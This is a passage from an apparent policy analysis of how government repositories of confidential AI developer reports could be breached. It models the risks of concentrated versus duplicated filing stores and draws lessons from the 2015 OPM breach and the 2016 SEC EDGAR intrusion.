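The value of filings to a thief depends on what the agency asks for. Figures that companies already publish are hardly worth stealing, but details of a single unrepaired flaw might be worth a great deal. An agency can therefore make its files a less valuable target by asking for less, and companies in other fields already want this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has been writing a rule on reporting cyberattacks that it expects to cover more than 300,000 entities. At town halls in June 2026, industry groups urged CISA to collect less,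 and many wanted the reports to leave out the victim's security measures, according to CyberScoop's *Industry's message on CIRCIA*. A health insurance group argued that shorter reports would be faster and more accurate. They would also be less useful to a thief, but without information about a company's security measures, a regulator can't tell whether those measures were adequate.

The claim that filings are worth more together is plausible for indicators of progress. One developer's shift of computing power to AI research agents suggests that the move worked, but the same shift at four developers out of five is much stronger evidence. Regulators want to make such comparisons too. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for governing AI, counts comparable transparency reports among the proposals' most important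 requirements. Charnock and colleagues suggest studying common templates. However, comparison adds little to the value of information about a weakness, since a criminal who knows how to get past one company's filter doesn't need to know about other companies' filters. Comparison also adds little to the value of California's current summaries, because each company chooses what to include. The claim would be much stronger for the standardized quarterly figures that ARI proposes.

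There is good evidence that attackers, or at least criminal ones, prefer richer targets. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) gives the example of malware for personal computers, which for years mostly targeted Windows. A formal model cited in the paper implies that rational malware writers would have ignored Apple's system until it had about a sixth of the market. But intelligence services choose targets somewhat differently. If a service's government has made frontier AI a priority, the service will try hard to get the two leading developers' filings, and it may not try much harder if the same repository also holds filings from three other developers.

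An agency could well be easier to break into than it should be, because it bears little of the loss from a breach. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) explains a well-known economic model of how much an organization should spend on protecting its data. The expected loss is the yearly chance of a breach times the value lost. Each additional dollar spent on security reduces this loss by less than the one before, and for a wide range of cases the organization should spend at most about 37% of the loss it would expect without that spending. If a breach also harms outsiders, the calculation should include their losses.

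Suppose a breach has a 5% yearly chance and would cost the agency $2 million in repairs and the companies $200 million in lost advantage. An agency that counted only its own costs would expect to lose $100,000 a year and would spend at most about $37,000 on preventing it. Counting everyone's losses would justify up to $3.7 million, a hundred times as much. (The 37% limit doesn't hold for every way in which spending might reduce risk, but the gap between the two budgets doesn't depend on it.)

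The best reply is that legislators can correct this by giving the agency a proper security budget. The repository should also be fairly easy to isolate, since ten developers that each filed four times a year would produce 40 regular filings, and perhaps a dozen officials would need to read them. But the theft of millions of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management in 2015 suggests that agencies may not protect such files in practice.

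The conclusion is true in the weak sense that any extra copy gives thieves another place to try, which matters unless they have already stolen the same information from the company. But this applies even to a single filing at a single agency, so it would count against nearly all confidential reporting. Anyone designing a repository needs to know how much risk comes from storing many filings together and how much comes from giving the same filings to several agencies.

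### A worked example

In this example, the figures are invented and breaches of different stores are assumed to be independent. Five developers each submit one filing. Each stolen filing does 10 units of harm, and a thief who gets all five can compare them, which does another 20, for a total of 70.

If one agency keeps all five filings in a store with a 5% yearly chance of a breach, the expected loss is 5% of 70, or 3.5 units a year.

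If five agencies keep one filing each, and each store also has a 5% chance of being broken into in a given year, the expected loss is half a unit per agency, or 2.5 units in total. The expected extra harm from comparing filings is close to zero, because a thief would have to break into all five stores in the same year, which has about a one in three million chance of happening. Even if any two stolen filings could be compared, adding 2 units of harm per pair, the total would rise only to 2.55.

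With five separate stores, the chance of at least one breach in a given year is 22.6%, which is higher than with a single store, but each breach would do much less harm. A minister would prefer the single store if avoiding headlines mattered more to them than limiting the damage, and five stores otherwise.

The single store does better than the five only if its yearly chance of a breach is below about 3.6%, because 3.6% of its 70 units is roughly 2.5, the average yearly loss from the five stores combined. That chance is a bit more than a quarter lower than each small store's 5%, which seems achievable if the agencies pool their money. For its least vulnerable databases, *Investing in Cybersecurity* uses an illustrative formula in which the first million dollars of extra spending halves the chance of a breach, the second reduces it to a third of its original level, and so on. Suppose every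 store starts with a 10% chance. Five agencies that each spent $1 million would reach 5% and together lose an average of 2.5 units a year. One agency that spent the whole $5 million would reach 1.7% and lose an average of 1.2. It would need to spend only $1.8 million to match the five small stores.

*Efficient Cyber Risk* (Brolley, Cimon and Riordan, 2020) offers some theoretical support for pooling. In its model of companies that provide infrastructure to financial markets, competition lowered security spending and could leave the companies more vulnerable than a single platform. This applies only loosely to agencies, which don't compete for customers. However, Geer and colleagues cite data from 300 enterprises in which large organizations took a median of 47 days longer than small ones to patch half of the flaws that nobody had yet exploited. A small office inside a large department might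 have to wait for the department's technicians.

Copying the filings to several agencies raises the expected loss much more than collecting them in one place. Suppose four agencies each hold the full set, and each again has a 5% chance of being breached. A thief needs to break into only one of them, so the chance of losing the full set rises to 18.5%. The expected loss is about 13 units a year, nearly four times that of the single store. To bring it back to 3.5, each agency would have to cut its chance of a breach to about 1.3%. Merging five separate stores into one added only one unit to the expected loss, and better security could more than offset that.

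### Shared software and richer targets

Breaches are often connected because organizations use the same products. In 2020, hackers exploited a flaw in SolarWinds' monitoring software. About 30,000 organizations used the software, and the flaw exposed around 18,000 of them (de Cornière and Taylor, 2024, *A Model of Information Security and Competition*). State and federal agencies also buy a lot of the same software, so a single flaw could expose several repositories.

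Suppose two percentage points of each store's 5% chance of a breach come from a flaw in software that every store uses, and that anyone who exploits it gets into all of them. Splitting the filings then helps less, because a thief who exploits the flaw still gets the whole set. Copying them also adds less risk than before, because breaches that would have happened separately now happen together. If every breach came from a shared flaw, all three arrangements would lose the same amount.

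| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss if breaches are independent | If 2 of the 5 points come from a shared flaw | If every breach comes from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One store with all five filings | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Five stores with one filing each | 2.5 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Four stores with all five filings each | 13.0 | 9.4 | 3.5 |

The last column is a reason against keeping copies at several agencies. Four copies are no safer than one against a flaw in widely used software, and four agencies also have four sets of employees whom a spy could bribe or deceive. Buying different software would not solve that second problem. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted about the theft of AI methods rated human intelligence operations and other threats outside computing as highly feasible for attackers at every level of skill.

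The example also assumed that a store worth 70 units attracts no more attacks than a store worth 10. De Cornière and Taylor's model drops this assumption. Each hacker in the model has a different cost of attacking and attacks only if the expected haul exceeds that cost. A target worth twice as much therefore draws twice as many attacks. A target twice as easy to enter also draws twice as many, and each attack is twice as likely to succeed, so it suffers four times as many successful attacks. The number of successful attacks is proportional to *v*²*n*, where *v* is the chance that an attack succeeds and *n* is the size of the target.

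If a store worth 10 units suffers 0.05 successful attacks a year, an equally vulnerable store worth 70 suffers 0.35, or about one every three years. Its expected loss is 24.5 units a year, almost ten times the combined loss of five small stores. This is the strongest form of the honeypot argument. But better security reduces losses by the square of the reduction in the success rate, because it both stops attacks and discourages people from trying. The large store's expected loss would equal that of the five small stores combined if each attack on it were a little under a third as likely to succeed.

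The model describes large numbers of hackers who each weigh their own costs, which fits criminals better than a few well-funded intelligence services. For intelligence services, the real figure probably lies between no increase in attacks and a sevenfold increase. But even a state can decide that a target isn't worth the trouble. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian analyzes a contest between one attacker and one defender, in which the attacker gives up if its costs are larger relative to its potential gain than the defender's costs are relative to its potential loss. An agency that cares only about its own $2 million repair bill is unlikely to win this contest, but one whose budget reflects the companies' losses might.

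Geer and colleagues have a simple way to compare a weak but obscure data holder with a strong but popular one. Suppose a small organization stops 75% of attacks and a large one stops 99.9%. If the small one would face a single attack, its data is safer with the large one as long as the large one faces no more than 287. Beyond that, the chance that at least one attack breaches the large organization exceeds the small one's 25% chance of being breached. If nobody would ever attack the small organization, it should keep its data itself.

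A state emergency office can't count on spies overlooking it as a source of AI secrets, because SB 53 names it as the recipient of the filings and the filing portal has a public web page. Any intelligence service interested in the reports knows where they are, so a weak state office can't expect many fewer attacks than a federal one.

The evidence on how concentration affects security in practice is thin. De Cornière and Taylor cite one study that found software makers released patches faster when they had more competition, and another that found the opposite. Neither study involved government agencies.

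### Several governments with overlapping reports

The emerging reporting rules look more like copying than concentration. The laws of California, New York and Illinois all require summaries of the risks from internal use of AI. New York's summaries will be confidential and quarterly, as Charnock and colleagues note. The EU's Code of Practice calls for reports on each model that describe how developers have used it, including to develop other models. By January 2027, four governments will be entitled to receive overlapping accounts of the same developers, which matches the number of agencies in the copying example. The White House's reporting system may add another government body that holds such reports.

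The governments' reports overlap only partly, and those in Brussels will probably be the most detailed. But a thief who wants to know about a particular incident can target whichever of several offices is easiest to steal from. No legislature planned this duplication, which arose because each government wanted its own information about the companies.

Varian's work suggests that a secret becomes less safe as more holders share it. Some kinds of protection depend on the holders' combined effort, some on the best effort, and some on the weakest. A document is safe from loss if even one holder preserves a copy, but its secrecy depends on the weakest effort, because a thief needs only one copy. In such a weakest-link system, the holder with the least to gain per dollar of security sets the standard for everyone. The others have no reason to do better, because their extra effort wouldn't protect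 the secret.

In practice attackers don't always find the weakest holder, so the other holders' security also matters, though less than one might hope. Suppose three agencies each have a 2% yearly chance of a breach and a fourth has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one of them loses the reports is 15.3%. Halving the risk at all three careful agencies would lower that to 12.7%, while halving it at only the careless one would lower it to 10.6%. California might protect its reports more by paying for better security in another state than by spending the money on its own, though its legislature seems unlikely to do so.

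When separate agencies hold the reports, each agency's security also affects whether attackers target the others. Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015), in *Multidefender Security Games*, found that defenders of unconnected targets tend to spend too much on security, because strong security at one target pushes the attacker toward another defender's target. When agencies hold copies of the same report, this diversion doesn't protect the companies, since the attacker can get the same secrets from another agency. An agency that only wants to avoid blame may still pay for the extra security.

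The opposite problem arises when a breach at one holder can spread to others. Each holder then has too little reason to invest in security, because some of the benefit goes to its neighbors. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses this idea, called interdependent security, to explain underinvestment in protecting AI systems in finance. Lou and colleagues studied both effects together and found that having more defenders doesn't always make things worse. When targets were strongly connected, moderate fragmentation led to serious underinvestment, but extreme fragmentation could come close to the best outcome. Predictions about how four or five governments would behave should therefore be cautious. Still, each additional holder of a copy adds risk unless the others become more secure.

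A common minimum standard would help more than general appeals to be careful. Varian shows that when security depends on the weakest link, it works better to set a level of care in advance and make parties pay for the harm from a failure only if they fell short of it. Making each party pay regardless of the care it took doesn't generally produce the right level of effort. Companies would probably struggle to collect damages from a government, so the practical equivalent would be to share reports with an agency only after the agency has shown that it meets the standard. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't impose this condition on the agencies with which officials may share reports.

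The FRONTIER Act would reduce the number of holders in one way and increase it in another. It would reduce the number by overriding closely related state laws, which should move most American filings into one federal store. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a post about the bill on the forum LessWrong, describes the override as limited to three specific functions, leaving states free to regulate how companies deploy AI. If Washington and Brussels were the only two holders, and each had the full set and a 5% chance of being breached, the chance of a theft would be just under 10% and the expected loss about 6.8 units, roughly half the figure for four holders. The federal store would be a richer target than any state's because it would also contain the auditors' findings and the unredacted documents, but the government would have one store to defend.

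The bill's opt-in for state attorneys general could easily undo this. If ten of them asked for copies and protected them equally well, there would be twelve holders, and the chance that at least one lost the reports in a given year would be about 46%.

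## What does the 2015 OPM breach show?

In 2015 the US government discovered that intruders had copied security clearance files on more than 21 million people from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the civilian agency that manages the federal workforce. The breach is the best-known evidence for the claim that agencies protect their files less well than the files' value warrants.

### What OPM kept, and why

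Anyone who needs access to US government secrets fills in a long questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, past jobs and debts. Investigators then check the answers and interview people who know the applicant. Before the breach, OPM ran these investigations for most federal agencies and kept the results, partly because the government rechecks people who hold clearances.

The files were unclassified but very private. They often recorded whether an applicant had consulted someone about a mental health condition, used illegal drugs or got into financial trouble by gambling, according to Krebs on Security (2016), a security news site. The government asks about these things to find out who might be open to blackmail or bribery, so the files give a foreign intelligence service a list of people to approach. Reports on failed AI safeguards would similarly show a foreign intelligence service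 that stole them which weaknesses to exploit.

### How the intruders got in and stayed

The fullest public account of the breach is *The OPM Data Breach* (2016), a 241-page report by the House Oversight Committee's Republican staff. It distinguishes two intruders, Hacker X1 and Hacker X2, each of which may have been a team.

An attacker had access to OPM's network by July 2012, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Timeline of Key Events*. Investigators inferred this date from malware they found three years later. The first traces of the operation against the background files date from December 2013, but OPM noticed nothing at the time. In March 2014, US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, told OPM that a third party had spotted data being stolen from the agency's network.

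OPM and US-CERT decided to watch X1 for a while to learn what the intruder wanted. During that time, X1 copied documents about the systems that held the background files. A witness who had worked on the response told the committee that these documents would give an attacker "more familiarity with how the systems are architected". They may also have contained account names, machine names and network addresses.

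On May 7, 2014, an attacker known as X2 logged in as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that did background checks for OPM, then installed malware and a backdoor, a hidden way to get back in. OPM didn't notice. It was still watching another attacker, X1, who was getting close to the background files and had loaded software that records keystrokes onto several database administrators' workstations. On May 27, OPM removed X1 from its network in an operation it called the Big Bang, but X2 still had access.

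In June X2 reached servers that supported the background investigations and probably the mainframe. In July and August it copied the background investigation files. In December it moved from OPM's network into a Department of the Interior data center that hosted OPM's personnel records, and copied those records. It copied the fingerprint data around March 26, 2015.

OPM discovered X2 in April 2015, when a contractor on its security team flagged traffic to a website called opmsecurity.org. Someone had registered the address a year earlier under the name Steve Rogers, Captain America's real name. X2 had been in the network for a little over 11 months when OPM discovered it.

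News reports often mix up the counts of what X2 took. The people whose fingerprints were taken are a subset of those in the background files, so they are counted in both of the last two rows of the table.

| Records | People affected | When X2 copied them | When OPM announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel files of current and former federal employees | 4.2 million | December 2014 | June 4, 2015 |
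| Background investigation files | 21.5 million | July and August 2014 | July 9, 2015 |
| Fingerprints | 5.6 million | Around March 26, 2015 | July 9, 2015, as 1.1 million; corrected on September 23 |

Defense One's *Second OPM Hack Stole Data of 21.5M People, Including Biometric* (2015) reported that the 21.5 million people in the background files were 19.7 million applicants and 1.8 million others, mostly spouses and partners. About 3.6 million people were in both the personnel files and the background files, so the two sets together covered 22.1 million. The fingerprint count rose five months after OPM discovered the breach because OPM and the Department of Defense found archived records that they had not yet analyzed, OPM (2015) explained.

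### Who did it?

US officials suspected Chinese espionage, but the House investigation gave little detail about who was responsible, according to CBS News. The committee's staff thought X1 was probably the group that security researchers call Axiom, and X2 probably Deep Panda. Dark Reading's *OPM Breach* explains that researchers regard both as Chinese state groups, and that the two used similar malware, infrastructure and methods at OPM. The staff concluded that the two intrusions were connected and possibly coordinated.

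This public evidence is circumstantial, and attributions to named hacking groups are less firm than they sound. Researchers had also linked Deep Panda to the theft of records from the health insurer Anthem, but the House staff attributed that theft to a different group. Still, China is by far the most likely culprit, and an intelligence service would have more use for clearance files than almost anyone else.

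### Which failures let it happen?

OPM's inspector general had warned about poor security for years. The House Oversight Committee concluded that the breach was preventable and that OPM's leaders had ignored repeated recommendations. This failure left several weaknesses unfixed that OPM already knew about.

OPM spent only $7 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2015, the least of the 24 agencies that the House Oversight Committee lists. It had spent the same amount in each of the previous two years. That is about 32 cents a year for each person whose records it lost in the breach. The first contract for credit monitoring, which covered only the 4.2 million people in the personnel files, cost $20 million, or nearly three years of the security budget. OPM's spending resembles that of an agency that considers only its own losses, not those of the people whose records it holds.

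Weak authentication allowed the May 7 login. Federal agencies were supposed to require proof of identity besides a password, such as a smart card, but only 1 percent of OPM's users had to provide it, according to Nextgov's *Chaffetz details where OPM went wrong, warns about future* (2016). The House staff believed that two-factor login for remote users would have stopped X2 from continuing to access the network. OPM introduced it in early 2015, after X2 had copied the background and personnel files.

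The contractor's credentials made X2's logins look legitimate, because a KeyPoint employee had good reason to use a background-check system. Nobody has publicly established how X2 got the credentials. KeyPoint's chief executive, Eric Hess, confirmed that the intruders had used an employee's account but could not explain how they got it, according to Nextgov's *OPM contractors in the crosshairs* (2015). KeyPoint had also been breached, though Hess told the committee that he had seen no evidence that the two intrusions were connected. OPM had dropped another background-check contractor, USIS, after a hack, but it kept KeyPoint.

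Poor logging let X2 survive the Big Bang. To evict an intruder, defenders need to know every account and machine the intruder has touched, and OPM had too little record of the traffic on its systems to see that there were two intruders. The poor logging also hampered the investigation. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) reported that the House staff could not fully establish how and when the attackers first got in, and that nobody will ever know everything they took.

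It is harder to blame any one step of the breach on OPM's old systems. Some were mainframes running programs in COBOL, a language from around 1960, and these made modern defenses difficult to add. OPM had also left Social Security numbers unencrypted. But X2 came in with a valid password, which would also have worked on a newer system, and encryption does little against an intruder using an account that is allowed to read the files. The systems' age mattered more for the repair. In June 2015 the inspector general issued a rare "flash audit alert" about OPM's project to rebuild its systems, which had begun without a full understanding of the existing infrastructure or the likely cost, according to eWeek's *Inspector Finds Efforts to Assess, Fix OPM Data Breach in Disarray*.

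OPM also underestimated the first theft. When the press reported it in July 2014, the agency said that no personal information had been lost. This was true of the documents X1 had taken, but OPM did not mention that they described the background investigation systems. X2 was copying the background investigation files that summer. If the two intruders worked together, X1's documents would have helped X2 find those files. An agency that receives AI reports should therefore guard the manuals and network diagrams of its repository about as carefully as the reports.

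### The Democrats' dissent

Elijah Cummings, the committee's senior Democrat, refused to support the report and released a rival staff memo the same day. House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016) focuses more on contractors. The attackers had stolen data about federal employees from private contractors as well as OPM, and had used a contractor's credentials to hide their first movements. The Democrats concluded that the government's security requirements for contractors were inadequate.

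They also defended Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer, who had resigned in February 2016 after the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, called for her to go at least five times. According to the memo, OPM caught the attackers with tools that Seymour had deployed, and a company that claimed to have found the breach during a product demonstration had not found it. The Republicans' dates support the Democrats on this point, since OPM reported the suspicious traffic on April 15 and the demonstration took place on April 21. But Cummings went too far in saying that nobody else had detected the attackers, because an outsider had detected X1 a year earlier.

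The two accounts of the intrusion are largely compatible, since X2 needed both a contractor's password and a login system that required only a password. The Democrats' point also applies to AI reports, because the FRONTIER Act's private auditors would have their own copies of their findings and presumably accounts on the government's submission system. Even if an agency's own security were excellent, the reports could still be stolen through an auditor.

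### Where the files went

By June 2016 OPM had introduced two-factor login for all users, limited remote access to government-owned computers, hired a chief information security officer and installed software to stop sensitive data from leaving the network. That year the president assigned the Department of Defense to build and run the computer systems for background investigations. The investigations themselves moved to a new bureau and then, in 2019, to the Department of Defense, whose Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) now conducts 95 percent of them.

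DCSA took ownership of OPM's old computer systems in October 2020, but they were still on OPM's network in September 2025, and the Pentagon was paying OPM to keep them there, according to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2025), testimony from Congress's audit office. The replacement was supposed to be fully working in 2019. By the end of fiscal 2024, the Pentagon had spent $1.1 billion developing it and $1.3 billion maintaining the old systems, and it expected to need $2.2 billion more. In February 2026, officials expected to finish the replacement in fiscal 2028, Government Executive (2026) reported.

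Auditors kept finding security gaps after DCSA took over the systems. According to GAO's *Personnel Vetting* (2024), DCSA had skipped some of the steps in planning how to secure them. GAO told Congress the same month that DCSA had also used an obsolete version of government-wide guidance to choose the protections for six of the systems. GAO made 13 recommendations, and the Pentagon had carried out all of them by September 2025, a much better response than OPM gave its inspector general before the breach.

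OPM has fixed the problem with its logins, but its logging is still inadequate. The OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit* (2025) found strong multi-factor login for ordinary users, including those who connect remotely. But it rated the whole security program at level 2 of 5, meaning OPM has written policies but does not follow them consistently. Ten years after poor logs hid an intruder for most of a year, 19 of the 55 systems that should meet the most basic federal logging requirements did not. The audit also found more than 740 security controls across 35 systems that OPM met only partly or not at all, and only 208 open plans for monitoring such risks.

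A whistleblower claimed that in June 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, sent software packages from OPM's retirement system to servers outside the government. The claim is unproven. House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) warned that such packages can contain passwords and keys, and asked OPM for an explanation. They did not know what these packages contained, and weren't certain that the servers were outside the government.

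Moving records to the military does not guarantee their safety either. From October 2025 until July 16, 2026, intruders had access to files at the Defense Manpower Data Center, one of the Pentagon's main stores of personnel information. They got in through a flaw in a file-sharing system and went unnoticed for nine months, according to Cluley's *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* (2026). The data was unencrypted and covered 2.76 million living people and 294,000 who had died. It included Social Security numbers and job details, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026).

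### How well does the comparison hold?

The OPM breach shows that a government agency could hold material of great intelligence value, receive years of warnings and still fail to put ordinary protections in place. A regulator of AI developers could easily end up in the same position, since it too would be a civilian agency with unclassified records whose theft would mainly hurt others. The breach can't be used to estimate how often agencies lose their files, because it is famous for being so severe.

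The stolen clearance files could also expose CIA officers who were not in them. The CIA did its own background checks instead of going through OPM, so China could compare the names of staff at the US embassy in Beijing with the stolen records and suspect that anyone missing was a spy. The CIA withdrew several officers from Beijing for this reason, according to Krebs on Security, which cites *The Washington Post*. The method works only for a thief who has nearly all the files, because otherwise a name may be missing simply because that file wasn't stolen. Having a complete set would matter much less with AI reports, since a thief with three filings out of five would still learn a good deal about those three developers.

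Scale is the most obvious difference. OPM had records on 22.1 million people, whereas a repository of AI reports might take in only 40 regular filings a year. A repository that small is easier to guard but also much quicker to steal. X2 needed about two months after getting in to find the background files and start copying them, which gave OPM time to notice, but it wasn't able to. Forty documents fit into one email attachment, and an alarm triggered by Social Security numbers or unusually large transfers would miss them. The agency would have to catch intruders when they log in or first open a file.

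The stolen OPM data also stays sensitive for much longer than most AI developer reports would. Nobody can change their fingerprints, and a drug problem from 2009 may still embarrass an official in 2040. Congress extended the victims' identity protection from three years to ten. In August 2026, with that protection due to end on September 30, lawmakers proposed extending it for life (DiMolfetta, 2026, *OPM breach victims could get identity protection for life*). Most of what an AI developer reports would lose its value within a year or so, so an agency could delete old filings. The government needs to keep clearance files for as long as people hold clearances.

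A long, undetected intrusion does more damage when the data is short-lived. A thief who copied OPM's files once had most of what they could get. In a repository of quarterly reports, an intruder who stayed as long as X2 would collect three or four rounds of filings, each current when it arrived. Late discovery would also make any warning to the companies useless. OPM told the public about the background files almost a year after X2 began copying them. If a developer reported a flaw that it expected to repair in six weeks, a similar delay would give a criminal the full six weeks to exploit it, and the developer would not learn of the theft until months after the repair.

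Krebs on Security also raises the worry that intruders who could copy OPM's records for so long might have changed them, for example to grant a clearance to a recruited spy. Tampering is a smaller danger for AI reports because the developer still has the original, and an examiner who suspects a change can ask for it again.

A new repository could avoid OPM's old machines. The federal office that the FRONTIER Act would create might also have a parent department that spends more on security, since the Department of Commerce spent $122 million on preventing and handling cyberattacks in fiscal 2015, against OPM's $7 million. But a new office usually shares its department's network, email, accounts and data center, and X2 got from OPM to the Department of the Interior because the two shared a data center. California's reports go to an emergency office that existed long before the reports were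 required. To benefit from being small and new, a repository would have to stay off its agency's existing systems.

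## What does the 2016 SEC EDGAR intrusion show?

In 2016 hackers broke into EDGAR, the system through which US companies file reports with the SEC. They stole earnings results, which traders used to buy and sell shares before the results were public. A theft of AI reports would resemble this case more than the OPM breach, because the EDGAR hackers took business documents that companies had sent to their regulator.

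### What EDGAR holds

EDGAR stands for Electronic Data Gathering, Analysis, and Retrieval. The SEC began experimenting with electronic filing in 1984 and made it compulsory for public companies within ten years. By the time the SEC disclosed the intrusion, EDGAR was processing more than 1.7 million filings a year, and people were viewing over 50 million pages a day, according to the magazine Financial Advisor. Most of these documents are public. An earnings report is secret only until the company releases it, but anyone who reads it before then can make a good guess at which way the share price will move.

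Before filing a report, a company may send EDGAR a test filing to check that the system will accept its format. A test filing doesn't need real figures, and in 2015 the SEC advised businesses that wanted to raise money through crowdfunding to leave confidential information out of theirs. But lawyers and executives told Financial Advisor that companies often ignored this advice, and one frequent filer couldn't recall ever removing anything sensitive. Companies have a reason to test the real document, since a test with dummy figures can't confirm that EDGAR will accept the version they plan to publish.

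The SEC held other confidential information, including a private database that its staff called internal EDGAR. In June 2017, it began letting more companies submit draft share-offering documents for confidential review, according to its chairman's *Testimony on "Oversight of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission"* (Clayton, 2017). The later charges concern only the test filings.

### How the thieves worked

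Most of the public details come from a criminal indictment and the SEC's civil complaint, which the main defendant never answered. The SEC (2019) alleged that Oleksandr Ieremenko, a hacker in Kyiv, bypassed EDGAR's login controls and then moved around inside the system. Clayton attributed the intrusion to a defect in EDGAR's custom software.

The indictment lists several techniques, including directory traversal, according to *Two Ukrainian Nationals Indicted in Computer Hacking and Securities Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). In directory traversal, an attacker requests a file from a web server using an address that leads out of the public folder and into a private one. If Ieremenko reached the test filings this way, he didn't need anyone's password, and the two-factor login that might have stopped the intruder at OPM would not have stopped him.

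Ieremenko first opened a test filing on May 3, 2016, and at first copied files by hand, according to *SEC Settles with Three in Edgar Hack*, a summary of the complaint on the legal blog SEC Actions. At 1:09 p.m. the next day, he took a filing with bad results from a company on the New York Stock Exchange. Less than two hours later, Spirit Trade, a firm with a Hong Kong address, began selling the company's shares short, betting that the price would fall. It made only $9,185 on that trade, but by the end of May it had made $496,740 from the filings of 17 companies.

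In mid-May the group automated the theft with a server that the SEC calls the "Exfiltration Machine". The indictment gives a minute-by-minute example from May 19:

- At 3:32 p.m. a company uploaded a test filing to EDGAR.
- Six minutes later the hackers copied it to a server in Lithuania.
- Between 3:42 and 3:59 a trader bought about $2.4 million worth of the company's shares.
- At 4:02 the company announced that it expected record earnings for the year.

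The stolen information was valuable for only half an hour, but the trader made a profit of more than $270,000 by selling the shares over the following day.

The hackers took thousands of test filings. Between May and October 2016, traders used them before at least 157 earnings releases and made at least $4.1 million, or about $26,000 per release. Companies normally report earnings once a quarter, so these releases must have come from at least 50 or so companies. That is far more than an anonymous source suggested when the news broke. In Fortune's *Here's the Latest About What the SEC Hackers Stole* (2017), a Reuters report, this person said that "a couple companies" had put real data in their test filings.

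### Why they turned to the regulator

Ieremenko had stolen earnings results before, from the newswire services that distribute companies' press releases. In August the SEC (2015) charged him, another hacker and 30 other defendants over a scheme that had run for five years and made more than $100 million. The hackers posed as newswire employees and customers, and recruited traders with a video that showed off their access. In May 2013, a newswire received a company's profit warning 36 minutes before releasing it. Traders started betting against the shares ten minutes after the newswire received the warning, and made $511,000.

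The 2015 charges ended the newswire scheme, and the court froze the defendants' assets. The indictment dates the start of the EDGAR plot to February 2016, six months later. The SEC's *Complaint* (2019) says that most of the traders in the EDGAR case had already traded on stolen press releases. Ieremenko was under indictment in New Jersey when he stole from the SEC's servers, which were in the same state. He used the same web browser and Romanian internet address in both thefts, which helped investigators connect them.

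A company's earnings release passes through several hands on its way to the public. When thieves lost access to one of them, they tried the next. The same could easily happen with AI reports. If a developer makes its own network very hard to enter, an intelligence service can look for the same facts at the regulator, or at another regulator with a copy. The regulator doesn't even have to be the best place to steal from. The newswires earned the group more than $20 million a year on average, while the $4.1 million from EDGAR, made in about six months, works out at roughly $8 million a year. (The SEC may not have found every trader who bought the stolen filings.)

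We can't tell from one group of criminals how often thieves move on in this way. But demand for unpublished earnings continued after both cases. In May 2025 the SEC (2025) obtained a final judgment against Vladislav Kliushin, a Russian defendant in a separate scheme that made about $80 million from hacked earnings announcements.

### From the patch to the disclosure

The SEC's technicians detected an attack on EDGAR in October 2016 and patched the flaw the same month. According to Fortune, they reported the incident to US-CERT but otherwise handled it within their office. At the time, they had no evidence that anyone had taken data.

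The hackers kept trying, sending SEC staff malware in emails that seemed to come from the agency's own security team. According to the complaint, none of the attempts after October 2016 appears to have reached test filings with secret information. Nextgov's *SEC charges nine in 2016 EDGAR hack, insider trading scheme* (2019) notes that, according to the indictment, the hackers also infected a number of SEC computers and used them to probe the network. If both are true, the patch closed only the way into the test filings, and the intruders still had a foothold elsewhere in the agency.

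Officials recognized the theft only because the SEC's enforcement division noticed a pattern of suspicious trades ahead of earnings releases. Officials then went back to the technicians and asked whether companies had been using real data in their test filings. Clayton, who had become chairman in May 2017, learned of the intrusion in August. On September 20 he told the public that hackers had exploited a flaw in the test filing system and that this "may have provided the basis for illicit gain through trading" (ThinkAdvisor, 2017). Michael Piwowar, one of the other two commissioners, had only recently heard of the intrusion.

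The chairman found out about the intrusion after about ten months, and the public after eleven. The delay embarrassed the SEC, which investigates companies for disclosing their breaches too slowly. By September 2017 every stolen earnings figure had been public for most of a year, so the warning came too late for companies to act on.

The technicians seem to have fixed the software competently, but they apparently didn't know that the files it exposed could contain real earnings, and the people who would have understood what that meant weren't involved. OPM made a similar mistake in 2014, when it treated the theft of its system documents as harmless. If a technician at an AI regulator finds a flaw in the filing portal, someone who has read the filings needs to hear about it the same day.

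Clayton now has a say in how the government handles AI reports. President Trump appointed him, as director of national intelligence, to lead the Super Intelligence Force, which is designing the federal system for reporting AI incidents. He is the same Jay Clayton who chaired the SEC (Combs, 2026, *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force*), and he was at work in the job in October (Gold, 2026, *The national intelligence chief steering AI*). Scott Kupor, the current director of OPM, is also a member, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton was not running the SEC, nor Kupor OPM, when the hackers got in, but both agencies have had to deal with the consequences. That experience is highly relevant to the task force, though it has not yet said how it will protect the reports.

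### Warnings, repairs and penalties

Auditors had criticized the SEC's security, though none of their findings described here concerns the flaw in the test system. A GAO audit found that the agency did not consistently protect its network from intrusion or monitor activity on it. In 2017 GAO reported 15 new deficiencies, including the use of unsupported software to process financial data and outdated network diagrams. In January 2017, three months after the patch, the Department of Homeland Security scanned a sample of the SEC's computers and found five critical vulnerabilities.

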